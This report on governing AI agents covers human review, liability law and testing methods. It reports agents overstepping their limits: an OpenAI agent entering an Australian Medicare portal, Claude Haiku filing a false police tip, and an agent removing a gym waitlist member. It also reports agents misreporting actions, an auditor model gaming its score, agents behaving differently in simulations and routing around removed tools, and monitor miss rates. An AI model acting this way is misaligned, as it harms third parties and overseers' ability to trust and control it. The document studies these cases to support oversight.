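These duties do not apply yet. The law firm Cooley reports that an amendment to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026 and extended the deadlines for high-risk systems. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has already published a guideline on applying Article 14, which organisations can use to prepare.

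### Which remedies have been tested?

IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or modify an agent's actions, since a low rate may mean they approve everything. It also recommends tracking how long reviewers take and looking for those whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'.

The override rate is hard to interpret when mistakes are rare. If one request in 200 is wrong, a perfect reviewer would reject about two in every 400, and about 13% of batches that size would contain no mistakes to reject. A manager could easily confuse that reviewer with a colleague who approves everything without looking. Response times are a little more useful, because nobody can read a three-page form in two seconds, but staff who know they are being timed can wait before clicking. IMDA gives no evidence that tracking either number improves reviews.

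A better way to audit approvals is to plant mistakes, as Anthropic did with its testers. If a caseworker catches six of 20 wrong incomes planted in a month, the office has a rough but direct measure of her performance. If she approves a planted error, the system must block it before it affects an applicant. The experiment shows that planting mistakes works as a measurement, but it doesn't show that regular tests would make people more careful.

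According to Green, research on earlier systems shows that training does not reliably eliminate automation bias, and explanations do not reliably help people recognise an algorithm's mistakes. More specific training might work better. X0PA, a recruitment software company in IMDA's case studies, teaches recruiters that its agents may misinterpret unusual career paths and have less confidence about candidates with little recorded history. It also shows recruiters the reasons behind each candidate's score. The company does not report whether recruiters catch more errors as a result. IMDA warns that the reasoning a model writes out may not accurately explain its actions, so a convincing explanation is not good evidence that an action is right.

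**Review after the fact.** For actions that staff can easily undo, a reviewer can check a sample later, as Dayos does with its lowest-risk tier. This gives the reviewer more time and doesn't delay the agent. However, anyone affected by an error has to wait for a correction, and a small sample will miss most rare errors. None of IMDA's case studies compares this method with approval in advance.

**Automated monitoring** has the most test results. Besides the 89% in the experiment, Anthropic reports a trial in which Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic improved its automated check, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* found that an earlier version of the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user authorised.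 With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The company warns against using the check to replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because different kinds of users may choose each mode, and because a model graded the harm.

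All of these results come from coding, where many dangerous actions are easy to recognise. A command to delete a live database is suspicious in almost any context, but a refusal letter based on the wrong wage looks like any other refusal letter. To catch the error, an automated monitor would need the payslip, the tax record and the eligibility rules, and it might misread the payslip in the same way as the agent. A welfare office should therefore test a monitor on its own past cases before reducing human review.

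### Losing the skills to judge an agent

Reviewers also need to know how to do the work themselves. IMDA gives the example of people who "vibe code", describing a program and letting an agent write it. They may be unable to tell whether the code is sound, however carefully they review it.

Experienced employees can lose their skills, and new employees may never learn them. IMDA notes that agents often take over the entry-level tasks that new staff would normally train on. In a welfare office, the first caseworkers to supervise an agent may have spent ten years reading payslips and would quickly notice an implausible income. Their successors might never have calculated an income by hand. Approval could become less effective over time, even if the agent, the request screen and the number of reviewers stayed the same. The office would also have trouble processing claims if the agent went down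 for a week.

IMDA recommends identifying the core skills of each job and giving people enough training and practical work to keep them. An office that handles 10,000 rent applications a year could give a random 5% to caseworkers without showing them the agent's assessment. At 20 minutes each, these 500 cases would take about 167 hours a year. Ten caseworkers would each handle roughly one a week. The office could then compare their assessments with the agent's and investigate the differences, which would also help estimate the agent's error rate. One case a week may be too few to keep a caseworker fully competent, so the office should occasionally have staff run the whole process without the agent and see how they manage.

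## Who answers when an agent causes harm?

Limits and human checks will sometimes fail, and people then tend to confuse three questions: who should have prevented the harm, who must explain it, and who must pay for it. Each question may have a different answer. Suppose the rent-support agent misreads a payslip and refuses a family's claim. The vendor was probably best placed to test how the agent reads payslips, the welfare office has to tell the family why it refused them, and a court could order either of them to pay. The deployer will usually face all three questions first, and it has few good defences. The responsibility of the companies that make the models is much less clear.

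### The parties and what each controls

IMDA describes a chain that runs from the model developer, through the companies that supply platforms, tools and finished agents, to the deployer and the end user. Applied to the rent-support agent, the main parties look like this:

| Party | In the example | What it can prevent | What it can explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The company that trained the language model | Weaknesses common to every agent built on the model | How it trained and tested the model |
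| Agent provider | The vendor that built the agent | Poor design, missing checkpoints | Its design choices and test results |
| Tool provider | The company that runs the document reader | A faulty or insecure tool | What the tool returned |
| Deployer | The welfare office | An unsuitable task, too much access, too few reviewers | Why it used an agent, and the reasons for each decision |
| User | The caseworker | A careless instruction or approval | What she asked for and what she saw |

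One organisation can hold several of these roles. An office that builds its own agent is both provider and deployer, so it can't blame a vendor for the design.

IMDA suggests that deployers divide duties among four internal groups. Leaders set goals, permitted uses and limits on data, and decide how staff escalate problems. Product teams design, test and monitor the agent and teach people to use it. Security teams set baseline protections and regularly attack the system to find weaknesses. Users attend training, follow the rules and report faults promptly.

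The accounting and consulting firm PwC Singapore divides responsibility in a similar way for three agents that draft sections of internal reports. The owner of the use case remains accountable for it, and a technology risk team advises on controls. The team that built the system watches for changes in the underlying model, and staff must check a draft before they use it. It is sensible to make the builders responsible for model changes, because an employee can't tell that a model behaves differently from last week.

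These allocations deal mostly with prevention. In IMDA's illustration, nobody is responsible for writing to a person the agent has harmed or for finding the money to compensate her. An office could test its own allocation against one plausible error, such as the misread payslip, by asking which named person would have caught it, who would sign the letter to the family, and whose budget would pay the arrears. If two teams each name the other, the office has found a gap in responsibility before it affects an applicant.

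### What a contract can shift

IMDA advises deployers to settle obligations with their suppliers in writing, particularly on security, performance and data protection, and to reconsider the deployment if gaps remain. The parties can agree in a contract which of them bears a cost, but the contract can't take away the rights of people who didn't sign it.

Suppose the vendor's contract caps its liability at $50,000, and the agent wrongly refuses 200 families who each lose $1,500, for a total of $300,000. Even if the vendor was entirely at fault, the office could recover only $50,000 from it. If the office compensated the families in full, it would have to pay the other $250,000 itself. The contract also can't release the office from its legal duty to decide claims properly.

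Contract terms that help the office explain a failure may matter more than those that cover its losses. The office needs the agent's logs, advance notice of changes to the model, prompt warning of incidents and help with investigations. Without these, it can't tell a family what went wrong, even with a generous indemnity. IMDA recommends asking suppliers to disclose how they handle data and to provide logs of tool calls. A small office may be unable to negotiate a large vendor's standard terms. In that case, IMDA suggests choosing another product, building one in-house or giving the agent less access to sensitive data.

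### A chatbot's promise

The best-known case began in 2022, when Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy, on another page of its website, did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay the few hundred dollars in dispute.

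In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

The Air Canada decision came from a small-claims tribunal, does not bind other courts, and concerned wrong information rather than an action. But if an airline is responsible for what its chatbot tells a customer, it is hard to see why it would not be responsible when its agent cancels the customer's ticket. Air Canada lost even though the correct policy appeared elsewhere on its site, so a disclaimer in small print is unlikely to give a deployer much protection.

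### Agency, contract and negligence

The word "agent" is misleading here because, in law, an agent is a person or company that acts for someone else, and a victim can sometimes sue the agent directly. Software has no legal personality and owns nothing, so courts generally treat what it does as the act of whoever uses it. Statutes on electronic commerce take a similar approach. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which most American states have adopted, two programs can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed the terms.

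Mistakes are harder, because the law often depends on what somebody knew. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), decided by Singapore's Court of Appeal, programs had traded cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange, Quoine, cancelled the trades and argued that the other side must have known the price was a mistake. The court looked at what the programmer of the other side's software knew, found that he had not known of any mistake, and held Quoine in breach of contract. This approach works for programs with fixed rules, but when a language model chooses its own steps, its programmers' knowledge reveals very little about a particular deal.

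Someone with no contract can sue for negligence. She has to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable organisation would, and so caused a loss that the law recognises. Each of these is difficult to prove when an agent is involved. Nobody yet knows what a court will expect of a reasonable deployer, although voluntary guidance such as IMDA's could become evidence of it. The applicant has only a refusal letter to work from, since the office and its vendor hold the logs. Courts in many countries are also reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss, which is the usual result of a wrongly refused benefit.

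### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will make some claims easier. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it will cover products that reach the market after that date. The 1985 directive still covers earlier products.

The revised directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A victim has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, they can also presume a defect or causal link that the victim has shown to be likely. The maker of a defective component can be liable along with the maker of the finished product, so the developer of the model inside an agent could be liable too. Companies can't exclude this liability by contract.

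The directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that the victim did not use professionally. Purely financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy don't qualify by themselves. A hospital patient injured by a defective scheduling agent might therefore have a claim, but the family refused rent support would not. The European Commission proposed a second directive to make fault-based claims about AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

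### Data protection law

Data protection law covers part of that gap. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data is the "controller" and is responsible for the processing. A person whose data an agent leaks can claim compensation for distress as well as for lost money. The welfare office would normally be the controller, and a vendor that only follows its instructions would have narrower duties. If the vendor used applicants' messages to improve its own products, it would be deciding why to process the data and could become a controller too.

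Regulators have begun to apply these ideas to agents. In January 2026, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office took the view that organisations remain responsible for the agents they develop, deploy or build into their systems. France's regulator, the CNIL, has also published a note on agents and data protection, which Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI* covers.

The GDPR also restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Having an employee approve each decision may not exempt a deployer from this rule. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. If caseworkers approve nearly everything because of automation bias, a court may give their approval little weight.

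### Where developers may escape

Rossini (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers. Their distance from the victim protects them, since the developer has no contract with the applicant and its terms with the agent's vendor may exclude most losses. The developer can also argue that the vendor's instructions or the office's permissions caused the error, and the applicant will rarely have the evidence to prove otherwise.

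Criminal law can be even harder to apply. Australia's offence of unauthorised access to restricted data requires that a person intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. An agent can gain access without any person having that intent and knowledge. *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, by the Australian law firm Sparke Helmore, describes OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July as occurring without human intervention.

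There is a reasonable case for leaving most liability with deployers. A developer sells the same model for uses as different as recipes and rent claims, sees little of how customers use it, and doesn't decide what an agent can reach. If a benefits office lets its agent suspend childcare subsidies without review, the office could have prevented the harm far more easily than the developer. Unlimited liability might also lead developers to withdraw useful models. And a developer can't take back a model it has released for anyone to download.

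This argument is much weaker when the same flaw appears in thousands of deployments. Only the developer can correct the model, and no single welfare office loses enough to justify paying to find the cause.

Courts may also hold suppliers liable under existing law. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant in the US alleges that screening software from Workday, a business software company, discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal judge let part of the claim proceed on the theory that employers had delegated some of the work of rejecting candidates to Workday, making it their legal agent. The judge did not find that Workday had discriminated, and the company denies it. Because Workday supplied a finished hiring product, the ruling would not easily extend to a company that had only trained the model inside such a product.

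### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending entered an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI had developed the model and was running the agent, so it was clear which company was responsible, and the dispute was mainly about how long OpenAI took to explain the incident.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates, based on documents tabled in Australia's parliament:

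- **19 June:** the agent enters the portal, which belongs to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare.
- **12 August:** by this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, following a review of past agent runs.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for security tips from the public.
- **11 September:** agency staff find the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
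- **15 September:** the agency confirms the weakness.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI's email. Albanese told the public on 23 September, 96 days after the breach.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information, and Albanese called the direct implications minor. A lawsuit over lost money would therefore have achieved little. Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, report that the company waited because it wanted to give a full account, and later accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The delay left the government unaware of a security flaw in its system for four weeks, when an incomplete warning in August would have let the agency fix it.

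The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, found the timing and method of disclosure inadequate. It also criticised the government. The government's procedures suited malicious attacks, and officials were unsure how novel this incident was, so they did not consider its wider implications early on.

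OpenAI apologised publicly on 29 September, and its chief strategy officer later apologised to a parliamentary inquiry. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) cites a Guardian report that the company will not face criminal penalties. The review recommended that officials consider a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a company's model engages in harmful conduct that the company has not taken reasonable steps to stop. Such an offence could largely avoid the problem of intent, since prosecutors could focus on the missing precautions. A court would still have to decide which precautions were reasonable for a technology that changes every few months.

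The AI researcher Toby Walsh wants the people who run AI companies to be criminally liable because he doubts any fine could be large enough to matter to them. The Australian government has accepted all 18 of the AI review's recommendations, but the review does not itself create a duty to report, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports plans for a regulator that could penalise companies that fail to notify the government quickly.

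### The false tip and the gym waitlist

In July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic published the case on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers unintended actions on real websites. Fortune and The Business Times reported that the tip was marked as spam and that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

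As with the Medicare portal, the developer was running its own model, and the harm was slight. But a false tip about a murder could waste detectives' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person, who might never learn where the suspicion came from. Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This was meant to prevent similar incidents, but it could not make up for the two months in which the police might have acted on the tip.

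According to Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*, the user in the gym case learned from his agent's messages that it had removed the customer at the top of the waitlist, moving the user from fourth place to third. The AI Incident Database dates the incident to 30 April, more than three months before ABC News reported it on 10 August. The next day, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) used the case to warn that agents may take shortcuts their users never approved. Anthropic and the booking software's developer did not respond to requests for comment.

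The member who lost the place had no contract with the user, with Anthropic or with OpenClaw's creator. The AI Incident Database lists the user as the deployer, so he has the same role on IMDA's map as the welfare office, but he has no lawyers, product team or security staff. A court might well hold him responsible, but the loss of a place in a gym class is probably too small to justify a lawsuit. Of everyone involved, the gym could most easily fix the harm by giving the member the place back, although it had done nothing except buy booking software.

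The injured party was not the first to discover the problem in any of the three cases. The police and Services Australia depended on a developer to tell them, and the gym member depended on a stranger. Hugging Face, a technology company with its own engineers, was better placed. It made its own breach public five days before OpenAI confirmed it, according to Smalley and Greig. A right to sue is of little use to a welfare applicant unless somebody also has a duty to tell her about the harm.

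### The moral crumple zone

Blame for an automated system's failure often falls on the nearest person. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies technology, named this the "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a human operator with limited control absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Public accounts of both stressed human error, although the operators had confusing instruments or had to take over suddenly from automation.

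Responsibility was less clear-cut in 2018, when one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber but charged the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators also criticised Uber's safety culture and its poor supervision of drivers, who had the tedious job of monitoring a car and seldom had to intervene.

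A caseworker who has thirty seconds for each approval is in a similar position. If the rent-support agent wrongly refuses a family, the log will show that she approved the refusal, but probably not that her manager halved the number of reviewers in March.

Naming a senior person is a common remedy. ASD's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* advises large organisations to make a named executive accountable for the risks from both their own and attackers' use of AI. GovTech's planned registry will record the officer responsible for each government AI agent.

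This helps only if the officer's powers match her responsibility. She should be able to refuse a launch, switch the agent off, read its logs and get enough staff to review its work. Without these powers, she is another crumple zone, blamed for failures she couldn't prevent. Even with them, she can't control what the developer does to the model overnight. It would be fairer to judge her on her own decisions, such as approving a task despite poor test results, than on every error the agent makes. In either case, the office should compensate the family without waiting to establish which employee was at fault.

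Named contacts also have a smaller benefit, which is faster warning. OpenAI's email went to an inbox that staff checked once a day. If the company had known whom to call, and had called, senior officials might have learned of the breach much sooner than nine days later.

### Robodebt

A benefit claimant cannot switch governments the way a dissatisfied passenger can switch airlines, so she needs reasons for the government's decisions, a way to appeal them and a remedy when they are wrong. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019 and used no AI agents, failed on all three.

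The scheme was meant to recover overpaid benefits. The Department of Human Services, which later became Services Australia, compared people's annual income from tax records with the income they had reported each fortnight. If someone didn't supply better evidence, the system spread the annual figure evenly across the year.

Suppose a woman earned $26,000 in the first half of the tax year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while she claimed benefits in the second half. Averaging gives her $1,000 in every fortnight of the year. The system would wrongly count 13 fortnights of undeclared income and calculate a debt. To prove otherwise, she would have to find payslips that might be several years old.

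In 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated in this way was unlawful. It later agreed to a settlement worth about A$1.8 billion, mostly in refunds and cancelled debts. A royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" in 2023, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

An agent that could read payslips might not make this mistake, but it could give worse reasons, since a model's explanations can be convincing without being accurate. Applicants need facts they can check more than a paragraph about the importance of fair eligibility rules. If the mother in the earlier example were told "We recorded your wage as $1,800 a week, from the payslip you sent on 3 May", she would see at once that the agent had mistaken her monthly wage for a weekly one.

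Appeals also failed to stop Robodebt. Tribunal members ruled against the department in individual cases, but the department did not appeal those rulings, and the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions. The department could therefore cancel the debt in each case it lost and continue the scheme. Suppose an agent wrongly refuses support to 100 families, ten appeal and eight win. If the office corrects only those eight cases, the other 92 families remain without support.

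A successful appeal should therefore lead the office to search for the same error in other cases. Agents could make this easier than it was with paper files. If the office keeps good logs, it can list every payslip the agent read as weekly and have someone check them all. A person should hear the appeal, with access to the original documents. Redress should cover the missed payments, along with late fees and other costs caused by the refusal.

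### What people should be told

A claimant who doesn't know that software read her payslip is less likely to suspect a misreading. IMDA recommends that users know, at a minimum, what actions an agent can take, what data it can access and what they are responsible for. Conventus Law emphasises telling people who interact with an agent from outside about its limitations and giving them a human contact for problems. Employees who use agents in their work mainly need training.

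IMDA illustrates this part of its framework with Workday, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies*. Personnel software is a useful example because it can have both kinds of user. If an employer lets an agent screen job applications, the recruiter needs to learn which candidates it tends to misjudge and how to overrule it. The applicant needs to know that an agent is involved, whether it can reject her or only rank her, which of her records it reads, and whom to contact if it gets something wrong. The plaintiff in the Workday lawsuit had to rely on clues, such as a rejection that, according to his complaint, arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied.

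An office can also use a notice to shift responsibility to the user. It might tell applicants to check everything the agent enters, then blame them for any error they miss. Some checking is reasonable, since an applicant knows her own wage, but she can't check an eligibility rule she has never seen. The tribunal in *Moffatt* saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of an airline's website against another, and a welfare office would have even less reason to expect such checking from applicants.

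Notifying users also doesn't help people like the gym member, who never used the agent. An office can reach them only after the agent has acted, so it should decide in advance when it will write to them. The letter should explain what the agent did, what information or decision it affected, what the office has corrected, and how to reach someone with the authority to correct the rest.

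## How can the public know that an agent is safe and reliable?

An applicant who has been notified that an agent will read her payslips still doesn't know how often it misreads them, and she can't test it herself. She depends on assurance, which is evidence from testing, audit or monitoring that a system behaves as claimed. Testers now have workable methods for producing this evidence, and Singapore has begun to accredit firms that use them. But the public sees very little of the results, and a good result may no longer apply after the agent's next update.

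### Checking the route as well as the result

A tester can judge a chatbot largely by reading its replies, but agents also act, and two agents can reach the same result in very different ways. Suppose two versions of the rent-support agent both submit a correct claim for the mother who lost her job. A tester who checked only the claims would give both versions full marks. But the first version asked for her consent, read two payslips and showed her the finished form before sending it, while the second opened her hospital letter, looked up a neighbour's tax record by mistake and sent the form without showing it to her.

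The tester therefore needs a complete record of the messages, the tool calls and their order. IMDA advises organisations to test an agent's overall accuracy, its adherence to policy and its use of tools before deployment. Robustness matters too, meaning whether the agent copes when something goes wrong. For the rent-support agent, the tests might look like this:

| Test | What the tester asks | A failure that a correct form would hide |
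|---|---|---|
| Task completion | Is the claim complete, correct and for the right benefit? | The agent gets the same claim wrong on the next attempt |
| Procedure | Did the agent obtain consent and explain how to appeal? | It never mentioned the deadline for an appeal |
| Tool use | Did it call the right tools, with the right details, in the right order? | It opened a neighbour's tax record before finding hers |
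| Robustness | Does it cope with a blurred payslip, a failed database or a hidden instruction? | It guessed her wage while the database was down, and happened to be right |
| Groups of agents | Do the agents pass on correct information, and no more than necessary? | One agent sent her whole file to another that needed only her wage |

### Task completion and procedure

An agent's average success rate is a poor measure of its consistency. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) tested three models four times on each customer service task for a shop and an airline. The best model, GPT-5, completed 79% of the shop tasks on average, but only 58% of them on all four attempts. If every task had been equally hard, it would have completed just 39% on all four, so the failures probably clustered in particular tasks. That would be fairly good news for a welfare office, because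 staff could look for the kinds of application that keep failing and handle those themselves.

The same study checked how the agents reached their results. Between 27% and 78% of the apparent successes involved a violation, such as misstating the company's policy or claiming an action the agent had not taken. When Cao and colleagues disqualified those runs, no model succeeded on all four attempts at more than 24% of the tasks.

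*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined legal procedure in more detail. It tested seven models on 120 tasks in six regulated fields, including banking, healthcare and government benefits, with another model playing the customer. It also turned American regulations into 53 rules that a grader could check. For example, a bank that requires written confirmation of an error reported by phone must tell the customer so and give the address. An agent can file the dispute correctly but leave this out, and a customer who never sends the letter may then lose some of her protection.

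The agents reached the right result in 582 of 840 runs, but they followed all the rules in only 116 of those, so about 80% of the apparent successes broke at least one rule. On government benefits, the agents reached the right result in 84% of runs, but did so while following every rule in only 4%, or about six of 140. Checking whether the agents followed the rules also affected which model looked best. Two models tied on results at 77.5%, but one reached the right result while following the rules in 22% of its runs and the other in 13%.

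One missing notice is enough to fail a run, so the 4% doesn't mean that agents harmed the other 96% of claimants. The experts who reviewed the rules were software engineers, and the seven models tested did not include the strongest of late 2026. A model did much of the grading, but it seems to have been slightly lenient, if anything, since it passed about 33 of 120 practice runs for procedure, while a human expert passed 27. Despite these limits, an office that checked only whether claims were correct would have missed the problem.

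### Tool use and robustness

To test tool use, the tester compares the agent's calls with what the task required. There is often more than one reasonable route, so the test shouldn't accept only one sequence of calls. Cao and colleagues found that the official scoring for some of the tasks they used left out legitimate routes and so penalised sensible choices. A better test of the rent-support agent would require a few things, such as consent before submission, and forbid others, such as opening a stranger's file. The agent could do the rest in any order.

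To test robustness, the tester can take an application that the agent handles well and change one thing at a time. She might blur the payslip, reword the applicant's message, make the tax database return an error, or hide an instruction in a document. If the agent then fails, she knows which change caused the failure. When the database is down, the agent may be right to stop and tell someone, so it can pass the test without completing the task.

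A fixed set of tests becomes less useful once developers know what is in it. In Singapore's 2025 trial, an agent tested chatbots, and researchers have since trained models to test agents. *PROBE* (2026) describes an auditor model that learns to search for plausible situations in which a particular agent will break its rules, including on tasks the agent appears to complete. This should find failures that a fixed list misses. But another model scores the auditor's findings, and the paper reports that the auditor could learn to raise its score instead of finding real violations, so people still need to check what it finds.

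### Groups of agents

Testing each agent alone will miss errors that pass between them, as when one agent recorded a monthly wage as weekly and three others then used the figure. Real World Data Science's *Testing Multi-Agent Systems in the LLM Age* (2025) recommends testing at four levels, beginning with whether individual parts give reproducible results. It also stresses communication between agents.

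The welfare office can test that communication by planting errors. The tester replaces the correct wage with one four times as high just before the eligibility agent receives it, then sees whether any later agent compares it with the tax record. If none does, the office needs a check at that point, even if the payslip reader is accurate. She should also run the whole group from start to finish, because agents that each work correctly can still undo one another's work or wait for each other indefinitely.

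### What 300 clean runs prove

Suppose an outside tester runs the rent-support agent on 300 independent applications and finds no serious mistakes. An agent that fails 1% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing this test (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049). The tester can therefore rule out failure rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not lower rates. The office handles 10,000 applications a year, so the agent could still make serious mistakes on up to about 100 of them.

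When a test produces no failures, statisticians can estimate an upper limit on the failure rate with a shortcut, the "rule of three": divide three by the number of runs. To show that the agent fails no more than once in 10,000 applications, the tester would need about 30,000 runs without a failure. That is practical if a computer can grade the runs, but not if a caseworker has to spend 20 minutes on each.

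The runs also have to be independent. If the tester uses 30 applications ten times each, and the agent handles each application the same way every time, she has learned about only 30 applications, and the upper limit on the failure rate is nearly 10%. She also has to notice the failures. If the grader misses half of them, 300 apparently clean runs are consistent with a failure rate of about 2%.

Even a well-run test applies only to applications like the ones in it. Suppose all 300 had printed payslips, but 5% of real applicants send handwritten ones and the agent misreads 40% of those. That would cause 200 failures a year, twice the supposed maximum, and the test would not have detected the problem. A new form, a different document reader or an updated model could also cause failures that the test missed.

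Attackers weaken the claim further because they repeat whatever works, so their applications are not a random sample. The tester should therefore report attacks separately, including what kinds she tried, how many times, and how much effort they took. If she combined attacks and ordinary applications into a single failure rate, it would depend mostly on how many attacks she included.

### Joint testing by governments

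Governments have tested agents together through an international network of AI safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on the network's third exercise, which had participants from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The network first published results in July 2025 (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025), so the models tested are old. The main purpose of the exercise was to learn how to test agents.

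Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two models each attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools. Some tasks were plainly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were ordinary requests, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hostile instruction. The rest were ordinary requests with a hidden risk, such as posting a list of tweets when one of them contained a password. People graded the full record of each run, and two other models graded it separately so that the institutes could compare the grades.

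One agent passed about 46% of its tasks on average across the languages, and the other passed 23%. There was no consistent pattern in which languages were safer. English looked slightly better overall, but only for one agent.

The pass rate measures both safety and competence. An agent failed if it helped with a fraud, but also if it refused a harmless request or couldn't work the tools. Around 30% of the harmless tasks in English ended in that kind of technical failure. The 46% pass rate therefore doesn't mean that the agent did something dangerous in the other 54% of runs. A welfare office should report failures of safety and competence separately, since failing to submit a form causes a different problem from sending it to a stranger.

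The comparison between human and model graders is probably the most useful result. One model's grades differed from people's on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other's on 23% to 41%. The models were usually more lenient. In one case, a grader identified that an agent had begun a harmful task but still graded it as an outright refusal. An office that lets a model do all the grading may therefore overestimate how safe an agent is, and should have people regrade a sample.

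Some agents also noticed that they were in a simulation, and testers saw at least seven instances of this in English alone. One agent created a false identity and used it to apply for an American social security number, while advising that such simulations be used responsibly. It is unclear whether it would have refused if it had thought the application was real. Tests should look as realistic as possible, because an agent's behaviour in an obvious exercise is weaker evidence of what it would do in real use.

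The fraud and leakage tests ran each task only once per language and model. The cybersecurity tests, which the UK led, show why this is a problem. Testers gave two other models 79 hacking exercises and let them try each one ten times. One model solved 45 of the exercises on some attempts but not others, and the other did so on 39. The result of a single attempt was therefore partly luck for about half of the exercises. The uncertainty shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

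Faults in the tests caused some of the failures. The instructions for one exercise gave the wrong file name, and that error alone caused four of the ten attempts to fail. When the testers removed one of the agents' two main tools for running commands, the agents often used the other to do the same thing. An office that removes a tool as a safeguard should check that the agent can't get the same result another way.

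### Singapore's pilot and sandbox

Singapore has tried to build a market for this kind of testing. In February 2025, IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, in which specialist firms tested finished applications from 17 organisations rather than the models inside them. The foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports that the organisations came from ten industries, in Singapore and eight other places. Twelve of the 17 applications were for internal use, and most had a person checking the output. Only some involved agents, so the pilot is better evidence about testing language-model applications in general than about testing agents.

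Deciding what to test took a lot of work. The participants were most interested in accuracy, compliance with their industry's rules, and harmful content. Except when testing for harmful content, they rarely used ready-made test questions, because those didn't resemble their own work. Most wrote their own, and some added deliberate attacks or simulated unusual cases. They graded the answers mainly with human reviewers or models, and many warned that model graders need checking.

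The AI Verify Foundation drew four recommendations from this:

- Test the risks that matter for the particular use.
- Expect to create new test data, since nobody has the right data to hand.
- Check the steps in between as well as the final output, which is a necessity for agents.
- Use models as graders, but calibrate them against people.

The participants also asked for common standards, more automated testing and a way to identify competent testers, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real-World Generative AI systems* (2025).

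The pilot became a continuing scheme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. This is a trial sandbox in which tests run on the deployer's or the tester's own systems. It doesn't supply an isolated environment or relax any rules. Nurdianah Md Nur reports in *Singapore moves to certify AI testers as companies struggle to judge them* that by May 2026 the pilot and sandbox together had covered 30 applications, including some agents, in 14 sectors.

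### The two starter kits

IMDA has turned these lessons into two sets of voluntary guidelines. One of them, the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), published in January, is for chatbots and other applications built on language models. It covers five risks, which AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library* lists as inaccuracy, bias in decisions, undesirable content, data leaks and vulnerability to hostile prompts. All five apply to the rent-support agent, but it could avoid them all and still submit a claim without permission.

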